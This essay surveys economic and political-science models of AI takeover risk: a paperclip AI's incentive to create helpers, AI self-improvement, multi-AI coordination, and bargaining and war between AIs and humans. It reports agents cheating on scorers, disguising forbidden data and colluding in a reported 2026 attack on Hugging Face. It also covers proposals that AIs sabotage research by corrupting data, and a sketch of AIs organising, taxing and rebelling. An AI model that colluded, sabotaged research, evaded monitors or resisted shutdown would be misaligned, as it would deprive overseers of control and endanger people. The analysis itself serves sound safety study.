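Standard economic models assume that people trade only when they want to. To study an AI that can take things by force, Gans borrowed the "jungle economy" that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 2007. It ranks people by strength, and the stronger can take whatever they like from the weaker. Using strength uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. The jungle still has an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by taking from anyone weaker.

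Gans's version has many humans, with strengths from 0 to 1, and one AI that wants paperclips. A human of strength $s$ owns resources $f(s)$, and the AI starts with none. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always turn more resources into paperclips, it takes everything. With today's methods, it would soon have no use for anything except metal and machinery, but Gans lets it spend resources on learning to make paperclips from other materials.

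The AI also has to acquire its strength. It starts at 0, and reaching strength $y$ costs $c(y)$. It can then take everything that humans weaker than $y$ own, which leaves it with

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

The AI keeps building strength as long as the next human's property is worth more than the extra strength needed to take it. If that is true all the way up to the strongest human, the result is what Gans calls a paperclip apocalypse.

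As an invented example, suppose humans own 100 units of wealth in total, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. If strength $y$ costs $40y^2$, the last increase in strength costs 80 per unit of strength and brings in 100, so the AI takes everything and has 60 left. If strength costs $100y^2$, the AI stops at $y = 0.5$, having taken 50 and spent 25, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. The AI must also fund each stage with what it took from weaker humans, so its first step must cost almost nothing. Gans notes that philosophers usually have the AI start by persuading people or trading services with them.

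### Why the AI holds back

So far the AI has acquired strength much as a factory buys machinery. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining strength requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. He bases the first assumption on the benefits of dividing mental work, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832.

A human moves first by switching on the paperclip AI. That AI can create a research AI to find better ways of making paperclips, a power-seeking AI to take resources from humans, or neither. A research AI could in turn create a power-seeking AI. After these choices, the jungle's rule applies, and stronger agents take resources from weaker ones.

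Gans's main result is that no AI with some other goal, such as making paperclips, will ever switch on an AI that seeks power. A power-seeking AI would spend all its resources on getting more power. It would be stronger than the paperclip AI and could take that AI's resources too. Even if something compelled it to hand over whatever it did not need for gaining power, nothing would be left. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, whereas it would have some if it did not create the power-seeking AI. It does create a research AI, which has no strength and so cannot take its resources. The research AI will not create a power-seeking AI either, because the power-seeking AI would take the research AI's resources.

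The result depends on his definition of a control problem, in which the new AI has different interests from its creator, is stronger than its creator, and wants more than the combined holdings of its creator and everyone weaker than its creator. A paperclip AI that could remove any one of these conditions would have no reason to avoid creating the new AI.

Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, so its existence could not make humans worse off. The second claim goes too far, because an AI that bought enormous amounts of steel would enrich steelmakers but also raise the price for carmakers, who could lose business even though every trade was voluntary.

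### How sure the AI would have to be

In a 2017 Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans argues that the AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it took the risk. That doesn't follow if the AI weighs risks against rewards. In the model, the AI refrains because it is sure to lose control, which is a much stronger assumption than some doubt about keeping it.

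Suppose an AI expects $W$ paperclips if it creates a helper and keeps control of it, none if it loses control, and $N$ if it doesn't create one. An AI that values every paperclip equally will create the helper if its chance of keeping control is above $N/W$. If it could make a million paperclips with a factory and a trillion with the world's resources, any chance above one in a million is enough. Diminishing returns make the AI more careful, but it still needs far less than certainty. If it values $x$ paperclips at $x^{0.1}$, it needs a chance of about 25 percent.

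Humans would be no safer if the paperclip AI lost control of a helper it had built. The helper would still seek power, and it would have no more reason to spare humans than to spare its creator. In Gans's argument, people are therefore safe only if the AI sees the danger in advance and takes it seriously. Because he assumes that some human will eventually switch on an AI that nobody can control, he is relying on AIs to be more prudent than people. That is defensible for a superintelligence, which would understand the consequences, but harder to defend for an AI that can build a stronger one without having much better judgment than its own engineer.

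### Improvement without a separate helper

An obvious solution is for the paperclip AI to give its helper the goal of collecting resources for paperclips. Gans replies that the helper could never be quite certain it had finished. It would keep itself running in case its creator needed it again, and keep gathering power in case it needed more, using up resources that could have become paperclips. As with Bostrom's AI that never stops counting its paperclips, such a tiny doubt justifies fighting only if fighting uses almost no resources. Gans's reply therefore depends heavily on the jungle model's assumption that using strength takes no resources. In his harsher cases, Thompson assumes the AI can control its helpers.

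The AI might also improve itself without creating another AI. Gans argues that specialisation is the better route to improvement, but the model treats it as the only one, which leaves out an AI that takes a slower route to avoid the risk. He acknowledges that an AI might be able to learn new abilities while holding itself to its original goal, which would make the catastrophe possible again, and says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this. Gans (2018) is bolder in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for a general audience. He treats an AI that rewrites its own code as becoming a new AI, so the original would have the same control problem with its future self, although the model does not include an AI that rewrites its own code.

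People might also give the AI its strength. Gans's paperclip AI starts with none, but firms sell general-purpose systems, and training one to write software or negotiate contracts may also teach it a good deal about breaking into computers or manipulating people. Such an AI might not need to create another AI that specializes in gaining power.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's two assumptions, both of which he thinks are debatable. He goes through the ways an AI might improve itself and argues that nearly all of them endanger its goals.

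Salib argues that even if an AI gave its successor the same objective it had itself, the inner alignment problem would arise at every step. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending wire, because that was how it earned its rewards. Its more capable successor might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be better at the original objective, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal that could have been bent. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys at least as much as opening chests.

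Current AI systems spread what they have learned across billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. An AI that could read its own goals in those numbers might copy them directly into its successor, but Salib sees no reason why an AI would be better at reading them than people are. He considers aligning a successor about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

An AI that copies itself exactly avoids the problem of training, and Salib's case is weaker here. He argues that an AI's goal will probably refer to itself, because training rewards it for the paperclips *it* makes, not those made elsewhere. A copy would then want to make paperclips itself and would compete with the original for metal. That may be right, but the same training could equally produce an AI that wants there to be more paperclips, whoever makes them, and such an AI could copy itself freely. Salib warns in a footnote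 that millions of human-level AIs working together might amount to a superintelligence. He also concedes that running on faster hardware is a relatively safe way for an AI to improve. He thinks people would probably notice if it had to build a chip factory, but an AI could rent servers instead, which people might be slower to notice.

### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI holds back also depends on the order in which it gains certain abilities. Salib considers three: improving itself, recognising that a better AI might not share its goals, and aligning that better AI. If it learns to align a better AI before it recognises the danger, it never has a reason to stop improving itself. If it recognises the danger first, it waits until it has solved alignment.

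Salib thinks recognising the danger of AI is easiest, improving AI is harder, and aligning it is hardest. Most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous machines, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that AI progress would level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

AIs that don't want more capable AIs to be built may be unable to prevent it. Firms improve AI because they want better products, and they already use AI systems to help with the research, whatever those systems might prefer. Salib accepts that humans could push AI past human level without AIs' cooperation, and suggests that AIs afraid of being replaced might stop them by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. He presents this as a way AIs might save humans from building something worse. But AIs would then be secretly deciding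 which technologies humans could develop, which could itself be a step towards a takeover.

### AI systems that align other AI systems

Gans's and Salib's arguments both depend on AIs being not much better than humans at alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence about this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results.

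On all ten problems, the agents' top method did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could learn from failed attempts, and their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes their method look better than it is.

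A smaller experiment comes closer to the case Gans has in mind, because the AI doing the aligning was the less capable one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment before Sonnet 5 began.

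These results make it harder to assume that no AI could ever align a more capable one, but they are still far from what a paperclip AI would need. Two points on the index is a small gap, and a score of 65 percent on an audit does not mean a 65 percent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence. The agents could also use benchmarks to check whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to failures nobody has learned to measure, and they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Even for flattery, which can be measured, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score in two runs that served as comparisons for weakened versions of the system.

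Sonnet 5 was also trying to instil standards that humans had chosen. An AI with its own goal would have to devise its own tests of whether a successor shared that goal, and a cleverer successor might pass them while pursuing a different one. But the AI could train the successor to imitate its own behaviour, which Chen and colleagues forbade in their main experiments.

The agents also sometimes disobeyed instructions. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some had tried to disguise forbidden training data so that the reviewer would not recognize it. Chen and colleagues do not think the agents were trying hard to avoid detection, so this rate may be a poor guide to the behavior of an AI that was trying hard.

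If AIs become good at aligning their successors, the argument that they will hold back from building them fails, but humans may also have less need for that restraint. They could use the same AIs to align new systems with human wishes, as Chen and colleagues have begun to do. Salib similarly argues that a world where alignment was easier than improving AI would be fairly safe. The dangerous case is an AI that can align a successor with itself before humans can align either of them. Salib thinks people could cause this by building a superhuman AI directly, since it would probably solve alignment before they did. They could also cause it by handing alignment research to an AI without noticing that it was misaligned.

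### People who want power

Gans's result applies only to AIs that start with some goal other than power. If a human switches on an AI whose goal is to gain power, it can pursue that goal without creating a dangerous helper, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to refrain. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, he calls this the greater risk and an "old-fashioned" one.

A would-be dictator who built a power-seeking AI would have the same control problem as the paperclip AI, and that might deter a careful one. But people misjudge such risks, and someone who expected a rival to build a power-seeking AI first might go ahead even after judging the risks correctly. People who don't want to be dictators might also acquire such an AI. For example, an investor who bought one of the "money-maximizers" that worried Drexler would get an AI with a goal close to the one Gans fears.

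## Coordination among many AI systems

Gans's paperclip AI has to create helpers it cannot trust. If other firms' AI systems were widespread, a misaligned AI might not need to create any, because it could look for allies among those already in use, though it would also have rivals among them. Barnett objects to premise 4 because no single AI is likely to outweigh all the others, and a group large enough to do so would face the usual difficulties of acting together.

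### Firms, nations and species

Barnett argues that wealth among people, revenue among businesses and power among nations today roughly follow a Pareto distribution. A few parties have a great deal and most have little, but one party rarely holds as much as 80 percent of the total. He expects a similar distribution of power among AI systems, so he thinks it unlikely from the outset that one of them could easily take over the world.

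How reassuring this is depends on how unequally power is distributed. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and the second strongest has half the power of the strongest, the third strongest has one third, and so on. The strongest then has 19 percent of the total, the top eight together have a majority, and it takes the top 36 to reach 80 percent. If power instead falls with the square of rank, so that the second has a quarter of the strongest's power and the third a ninth, the strongest has 61 percent and the top three have 83 percent. An alliance with 80 percent of the power would then need only three members instead of 36, which would make it much easier to arrange.

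The history of nations also supports Barnett less than it first seems to. Kokotajlo (2019) argues that any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He infers that a power 30 years ahead of the rest could have taken over the world. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. No great power got 30 years ahead, which fits Barnett's view that such leads are rare. But four months is a short lead for one AI developer to have over another.

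One reader of Barnett's argument asked why his comparisons left out biological species. Humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees, a far more lopsided relationship than any between two large firms. Hanson argues that humans became dominant because separate species cannot easily share innovations. Firms, by contrast, can license each other's inventions and hire each other's staff, and people who work for neither can buy shares in both. As long as humans can share in AI progress in similar ways, firms are a reasonable comparison. If humans could no longer adopt what AI systems invent or offer them anything they wanted, species would be a better one. Barnett's forecast partly allows for this possibility. He puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, but considers one significantly more likely in the very long run.

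Humans also displaced other animals without acting as a single agent. Another critic similarly notes that Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. AI systems could likewise compete with one another while taking control of human institutions. Barnett replies that the colonisers and the colonised had separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AI systems will inherit human laws. That difference is real, but his answer now depends on the strength of the law rather than the number of competitors. Competition can stop any one AI from ruling the others and still fail to protect people who are too weak to compete.

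### Merging goals

The most complete form of unity would be a merger, in which two AIs give their resources to a single successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each controls 50 units of resources but spends 5 guarding against the other. A successor that valued both products equally could put those 10 units into production, using 50 for each product instead of 45. Both AIs gain, and neither has to trust the other afterwards.

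AI systems that merge into a shared successor have to trust it. Salib's argument that an AI would struggle to pass its goal on to a stronger AI applies here too, and each partner would also want to skew the successor toward its own goals. Barnett points out that today's AIs cannot merge in this way, and he expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually. Power would then also become concentrated gradually, and people could see the harm and pull back before it became extreme. He thinks humans will hand over control of the world while AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people are, leaving the problem of flawless coordination to later and wiser minds.

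A reader objected that engineers already merge models by combining their numerical parameters. Barnett answered that this doesn't reliably produce an agent that pursues both models' goals, which seems right. The reader then asked why we should infer much about future AIs from the limits of current ones, and that is harder to answer. Other readers disputed the assumption that people would pull back. Governments have known about the harms of climate change for decades but have struggled to agree on costly measures against them. A gradual change can also be fast. If AI systems make important decisions much faster than people do, their ability to coordinate could grow in many small steps within a few months.

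### Copies and shared reasoning

AI systems might not need to merge if they were already copies of the same model. A developer can run a very large number of copies, and it may seem obvious that they would cooperate.

Barnett doubts that most AIs will be copies of one another, because he expects several developers to train competing models and adapt them for different uses. One reader expected the opposite, because the best model costs billions to build and customers have little reason to pay for the second best. If that is right, most AI systems in use could be derived from one or two models.

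Barnett's second answer is that even exact copies may have conflicting interests if, as Salib expects, each copy's goal refers to itself. If two copies each want money in their own account, each loses whatever the other takes. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, after words such as "I" and "here", whose meaning depends on who is speaking and where.

Copies with selfish goals might still cooperate if they recognised that they reason alike. Suppose two AIs must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. On the usual analysis, each should betray, since it gets more points that way whatever the other does. Under logical decision theory, an approach that some AI safety researchers favour, an agent treats its choice as determining what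 every agent running the same reasoning will do. Two exact copies would therefore cooperate, since each would expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from betraying.

The argument weakens as the agents become less alike. If $q$ is the probability that the other AI makes the same choice, cooperating is better when

$$3q > q + 5(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 71 percent. Copies of one model might easily meet that condition, while models from rival developers might not.

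Barnett replies that this misses what makes coordination difficult. Members of a group have to share information and fit their efforts together without wasting too much time, and this is hard in large organisations even when their staff want the same thing. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a group of 1,200 has about 719,000. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but then the people at the top know less about what is happening below. AI systems can exchange messages much faster than people, so coordination may be easier for them, but they would still have to decide who does what.

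### Grievances and the steps towards an AI government

Finally, AI systems with quite different goals might unite over a shared grievance against humans, such as their owners' power to switch them off or their own inability to own anything. Barnett considers this problem significant but solvable, and suggests giving AI systems legal rights.

A reader suggested to Barnett that misaligned AIs with an advantage over humans might expect to lose it soon, either because people were getting better at alignment or because newer AIs with other goals would replace them. They would then have to use their power quickly, and it is hard to negotiate the transfer of a large share of the world's power in a hurry. Barnett denied that misaligned AIs would form one camp against an aligned one, since he expects shifting groups of humans and AIs on all sides. But he agreed that the problem was real, and found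 it a much stronger argument for a sudden, violent takeover than the others he had answered.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes how AI systems with roughly human abilities might organise. They could begin with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They might then pool resources for things that benefit all of them, such as research on AI capabilities, and later adopt rules for making collective decisions, perhaps using online polls. After that, they could fund police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from hostile humans and rogue AIs. A force strong enough to resist a small state could also collect taxes. Cryptocurrency would let them pool money without a human government's help, and they could use cyberattacks to punish members that refused to pay.

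An economist would expect free-riding at the second step. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of value to contribute to research, and the contribution brings 0.01 units to each of 1,000 AIs. The group gains 10 units, but the contributor gets back only 0.01, so a selfish AI leaves the research to others. Human groups usually solve this problem with taxes, which come later in Goldstein's sequence. The early steps would also be fairly public, and a strike would alert people that AI systems had learned to act together.

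Goldstein does not think AI systems need to get that far. Most wars today are civil wars, and they cause most war casualties. If humans kept AI systems as something like slaves within existing states, the two might come to resemble ethnic groups in conflict within one country. Poorly coordinated AI systems could still wage a guerrilla war and disrupt human government. He is especially concerned about states with weak political institutions, where AI rebels might win and found their own state. This is a lower bar than the one Barnett has in mind, since rebels can do enormous damage without coming close to taking over the world.

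### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart organised themselves on a large scale. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete in the prescribed way. Agents looking for ways to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software repository they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

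Most of the attackers were trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. They had already found a way to generate the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. The scorer had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it.

The agents divided up the labour without instructions. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed rules for claiming ownership of shared files and vetoing risky actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

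The agents also often failed to coordinate, ignoring requests to wait and overwriting each other's work. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. This is roughly what Barnett would expect from AIs that coordinate about as well as people do. Even so, the agents coordinated well enough to break into a real company.

The agents did better at sharing burdens, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. One agent with much of its budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chances by looking at an answer.

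That reasoning makes the sacrifices less remarkable than they sound. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to add 3 among its peers, so it would volunteer even if it cared about each peer's success only 1 percent as much as its own. Agents with a better chance of passing might have been less willing to end their runs.

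None of the routes that Barnett considers describes the incident very well. The agents did not merge, and many had different tasks. About 95 percent were copies of one internal research model, which may have helped them cooperate, but the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and they also joined in. All of them faced the same obstacle, the scorer, and would have benefited from a way to fool it. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate this, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation was spontaneous and how much was a habit learned in training.

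The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they warn that the model may have made the agents' coordination seem more impressive than it was.

One of Barnett's readers, who builds machine-learning platforms, had argued that engineers could make coordination almost impossible by cutting off communication between AIs. The incident counts against assuming that developers will manage to cut it off, since even a shared store of software was enough for these agents to find one another. It doesn't refute the reader's argument, because the agents were never fully cut off.

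### Informers and rival developers

A conspiracy is hard to keep secret, and harder the more members it has. Suppose 700 AIs join a plot and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it to humans. The chance that none reports it is $0.999^{700}$, or about 50 percent. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is less than 0.1 percent. This supports Barnett's position, because a plot that needs many members probably has to include many that might inform on it.

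But copies do not decide independently. If all 700 would respond to the situation in the same way, it is as if only one were deciding, and the probability that the plot stays secret is 99.9 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. So even selfish copies with no particular loyalty to one another could be dangerous together, because they share a disposition to keep quiet.

No agent in the Hugging Face incident alerted humans or otherwise reported the misconduct outside the group. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few agents refused particular actions. One declined to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset but sent its objection only to the other agents. Developers could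 give agents a channel for reporting misconduct and reward them for using it, much as competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses.

Both models in the incident came from OpenAI, so it provides no direct evidence about whether AI systems from rival developers would cooperate. Such systems would probably differ more in their training, which makes them less likely to all stay silent for the same reason. They might also share fewer interests. When customers abandon one firm's model, a rival's model usually gets the work, so a threat of replacement that unites copies of one model could divide them from its competitors. But if several developers train their agents to help other agents, an agent might help another largely regardless of which company built it.

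A better test of Barnett's objection would put agents from several developers in the same environment, give them an incentive to collude against their users, and reward any agent that reported the others. If he is right, these agents should find it harder to form alliances, and should break them sooner, than copies of a single model would.

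## War and bargaining between AI and humans

Barnett's second objection is that even an AI or alliance of AIs that could defeat everyone else would probably do better by trading under the law, since fighting is wasteful and risky. He also thinks human weakness would make a war easier to win but less worth fighting, because an opponent who is easy to beat poses little threat. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he adds that people already live among powerful agents who don't share their values, and that those agents rarely try to take over by violence. One could answer that those agents mostly face police forces and rivals as strong as themselves.

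His claim about waste rests on a well-known result in political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders fight when both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy things they could have shared. He showed that under very broad conditions, some peaceful settlement is better for both sides than war. Anyone who predicts a war between rational opponents therefore has to explain why they fail to reach such a settlement.

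### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$, and the war destroys a fraction $d$ of the resources. A can then expect $p(1-d)$ from war, and B can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. A will accept any share $x$ that is at least as large as what it expects from war, and B will agree if the remainder, $1-x$, is at least as large as what B expects. Both conditions hold when

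$$p(1-d) \le x \le 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

These shares make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is always $d$, because war would destroy that much of what the two sides could otherwise divide.

If an AI has an even chance of defeating humanity in a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both sides could therefore accept any peaceful split that gives the AI between 40% and 60%, and a risk-averse AI would settle for less than 40%.

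If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent of the world's resources, the AI can expect about 98 percent of them from war and humans about 1 percent. A deal is still possible, but it leaves humans with only 1 to 2 percent. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) analyses a version of the model in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything that war would have destroyed. Humans would therefore get about 2 percent if they made the offer and about 1 percent if the AI did.

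Barnett is right that even an AI almost certain to win can gain from a settlement. But the terms depend on what each side could win by fighting, regardless of what it owns today. Humans own nearly everything now, and they would have to hand over about 98 percent of it to avoid war. They might not stay poor, because if AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1 percent of it would equal everything humans have today. But they would have to survive on far less until that growth arrived.

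In this model humans always make the concession, because a side that knows what its opponent will accept never does better by fighting. Powell finds this hard to reconcile with history. In the 1930s, Britain and France repeatedly made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure how much he wanted. By 1939 Britain was more certain, and it chose to fight. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. People who learned exactly what a powerful AI wanted might also choose to fight.

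### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about $p$, the AI's chance of winning. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything ($d = 0.2$), and the AI puts $p$ at 70 percent while humans put it at 30 percent. The AI will demand at least 56 percent of everything, and humans will concede at most 44 percent. In general, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of $p$ exceeds the humans' estimate by no more than $d/(1-d)$. That allows a gap of 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of everything, but only about one point when it would destroy 1 percent. Easy conquest is therefore a problem for Barnett's argument, because the less a war would destroy, the more closely the two sides must agree about who would win.

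Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and they might fight over computer networks instead of land. Even developers cannot fully explain how their systems work, and a system may use tactics it never showed in testing. This uncertainty would not matter if both sides reached the same estimate, but AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. A leader who thought so would in effect put the human chance of victory at 100 percent and see no reason to negotiate.

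Each side has a reason to mislead the other when they compare their evidence. Suppose humans don't know whether an AI is strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. War would again destroy a fifth of everything, so a strong AI will accept no less than 0.64 and a weak one no less than 0.24. If humans offer 0.64, they avoid war and keep 0.36. If they offer 0.24, they keep 0.76 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they must fight and can expect only 0.16. The low offer is better on average if they think the probability that the AI is weak is above one third. At even odds, they would make the low offer and accept a 50 percent chance of war.

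A strong AI can't convince humans that it is strong just by saying so, since a weak one would say the same. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe why, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have private information about their military strength. A claim to be strong is believable only if making it carries a risk of war. If the only private information is how much each side minds fighting, dividing what is in dispute in proportion to strength satisfies both.

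An AI might demonstrate its strength to prove it, but this could be self-defeating. If it showed people how it could shut down their power grid, for example, they would learn what to repair. Fighting can also reveal how strong each side is. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's strength well. They could then make peace, unless the first attack had already decided the war.

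### Shifts in power

Two sides that fully agree on how strong each of them is may still fight if that strength is about to change. This is called a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal, but it fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it later.

Suppose resources worth 1 are at stake in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy a tenth of the resources in both, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans have an 80 percent chance of winning now, but by the second period their chance will have fallen to 10 percent. If they fight now, they can expect

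$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 1.44.$$

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most everything, or 1, in the first period. In the second period the AI could expect $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ from war, so it will leave humans at most 0.19. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.19 to humans, and they attack.

A better deal exists for both. If humans took everything in the first period and half in the second, they would have 1.5. The AI would have 0.5, compared with the 0.36 it can expect from an early war, so it would willingly promise to accept this split. But once it was stronger, it would do better to break the promise and demand at least 0.81, and humans can foresee that. Fearon attributes preventive wars to this inability to make binding promises rather than to the growth of one side's power as such.

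Whether the humans need to attack depends on the size of the shift. If their chance fell only to 40 percent, peace could be worth up to 1.46 to them, and they would have no need to attack. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over strategic territory. Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts because systems improve with more data and computing power, new abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may come to improve themselves. He would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

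AIs would have reason to resist limits on self-improvement, and compromise would be difficult because any right to self-improvement is a source of power. An off switch raises the same problem because accepting one weakens the AI. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. Baliga and Sjöström describe a related problem, in which paying an enemy can make it a bigger threat. They call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They add that a series of short-term deals may still keep the peace if power rises smoothly with wealth and the side receiving the payments can keep short-term promises.

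The peaceful course that Barnett describes could also shift power towards AI, because an AI that lawfully earns and invests money grows stronger every year. One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected misaligned AIs to favour plans that looked harmless but improved their position for later. Humans who noticed this would have reason to act while they still could, and an AI that expected this would have reason to strike first.

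While people still control the hardware, they can act early by switching a system off or deciding not to build a stronger one, which is far less destructive than a war between states. But humanity does not decide as a single actor, though the model assumes it does. A firm that profits from its AI this year bears only a small part of the loss if humans are weaker in ten years. Leaders may also start a war that their people would be better off without. Goldstein suggests that politicians might blame AIs for lost jobs and attack them as a diversion.

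### First strikes and total war

The advantage of surprise can also prevent a settlement. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. An attacker can then expect to end up with $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ of the original resources. Each side therefore needs at least 56 percent to prefer peace, and no division gives both of them that much. Cyberattacks might well offer an advantage this large, since defenders can often repair a weakness once they know about it.

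Baliga and Sjöström show how fear of a first strike can spread. In their model, most possible opponents want peace but would rather attack than be attacked. A small chance of meeting a true aggressor is enough to make the least reluctant of them attack, which gives slightly more reluctant ones a reason to attack, and so on. Under some conditions everyone attacks, although all of them would prefer peace to the war that follows. The chain cannot reach everyone if some possible opponents would never attack, so it would help if developers could build such AIs and prove that they had.

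Goldstein also worries about how far a war would escalate. In his example, each side can fight a limited war or a total one. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting itself only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

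Human armies have kept wars limited partly through what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline, a national border or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these lines depend on symmetry, as when an army spares enemy cities so that its own will be spared. AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect, germs cannot infect them, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein fears that a war without these lines would tend to become total.

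AIs would still share some of humans' vulnerability, because they depend on chips and power stations that humans could threaten or spare. Goldstein revives a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists" of retaliation, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be fought over its borders instead of either side's survival.

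Powell points out that even in a stable peace, rivals have to keep paying for the forces that deter each other, and may prefer a single war to a permanent military budget. Suppose deterrence uses up 15 percent of all resources for as long as peace lasts, while a war would destroy 10 percent and leave the winner with nobody to guard against. The two sides would have 85 percent to share in peace, but their expected shares from war would total 90 percent, so no peaceful division could give both sides at least what they expect from war. Barnett's point that war is wasteful is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the resources needed to keep the peace.

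### When seizure is an AI's best option

Fearon's model assumes that each side plans sensibly and wants as much as it can get. Carlsmith sets out further conditions for an AI to seek power against its makers' wishes. It must stick to its plans and consider plans for gaining power. It must also care about results in the world far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into another data centre, even if the extra computing power would help.

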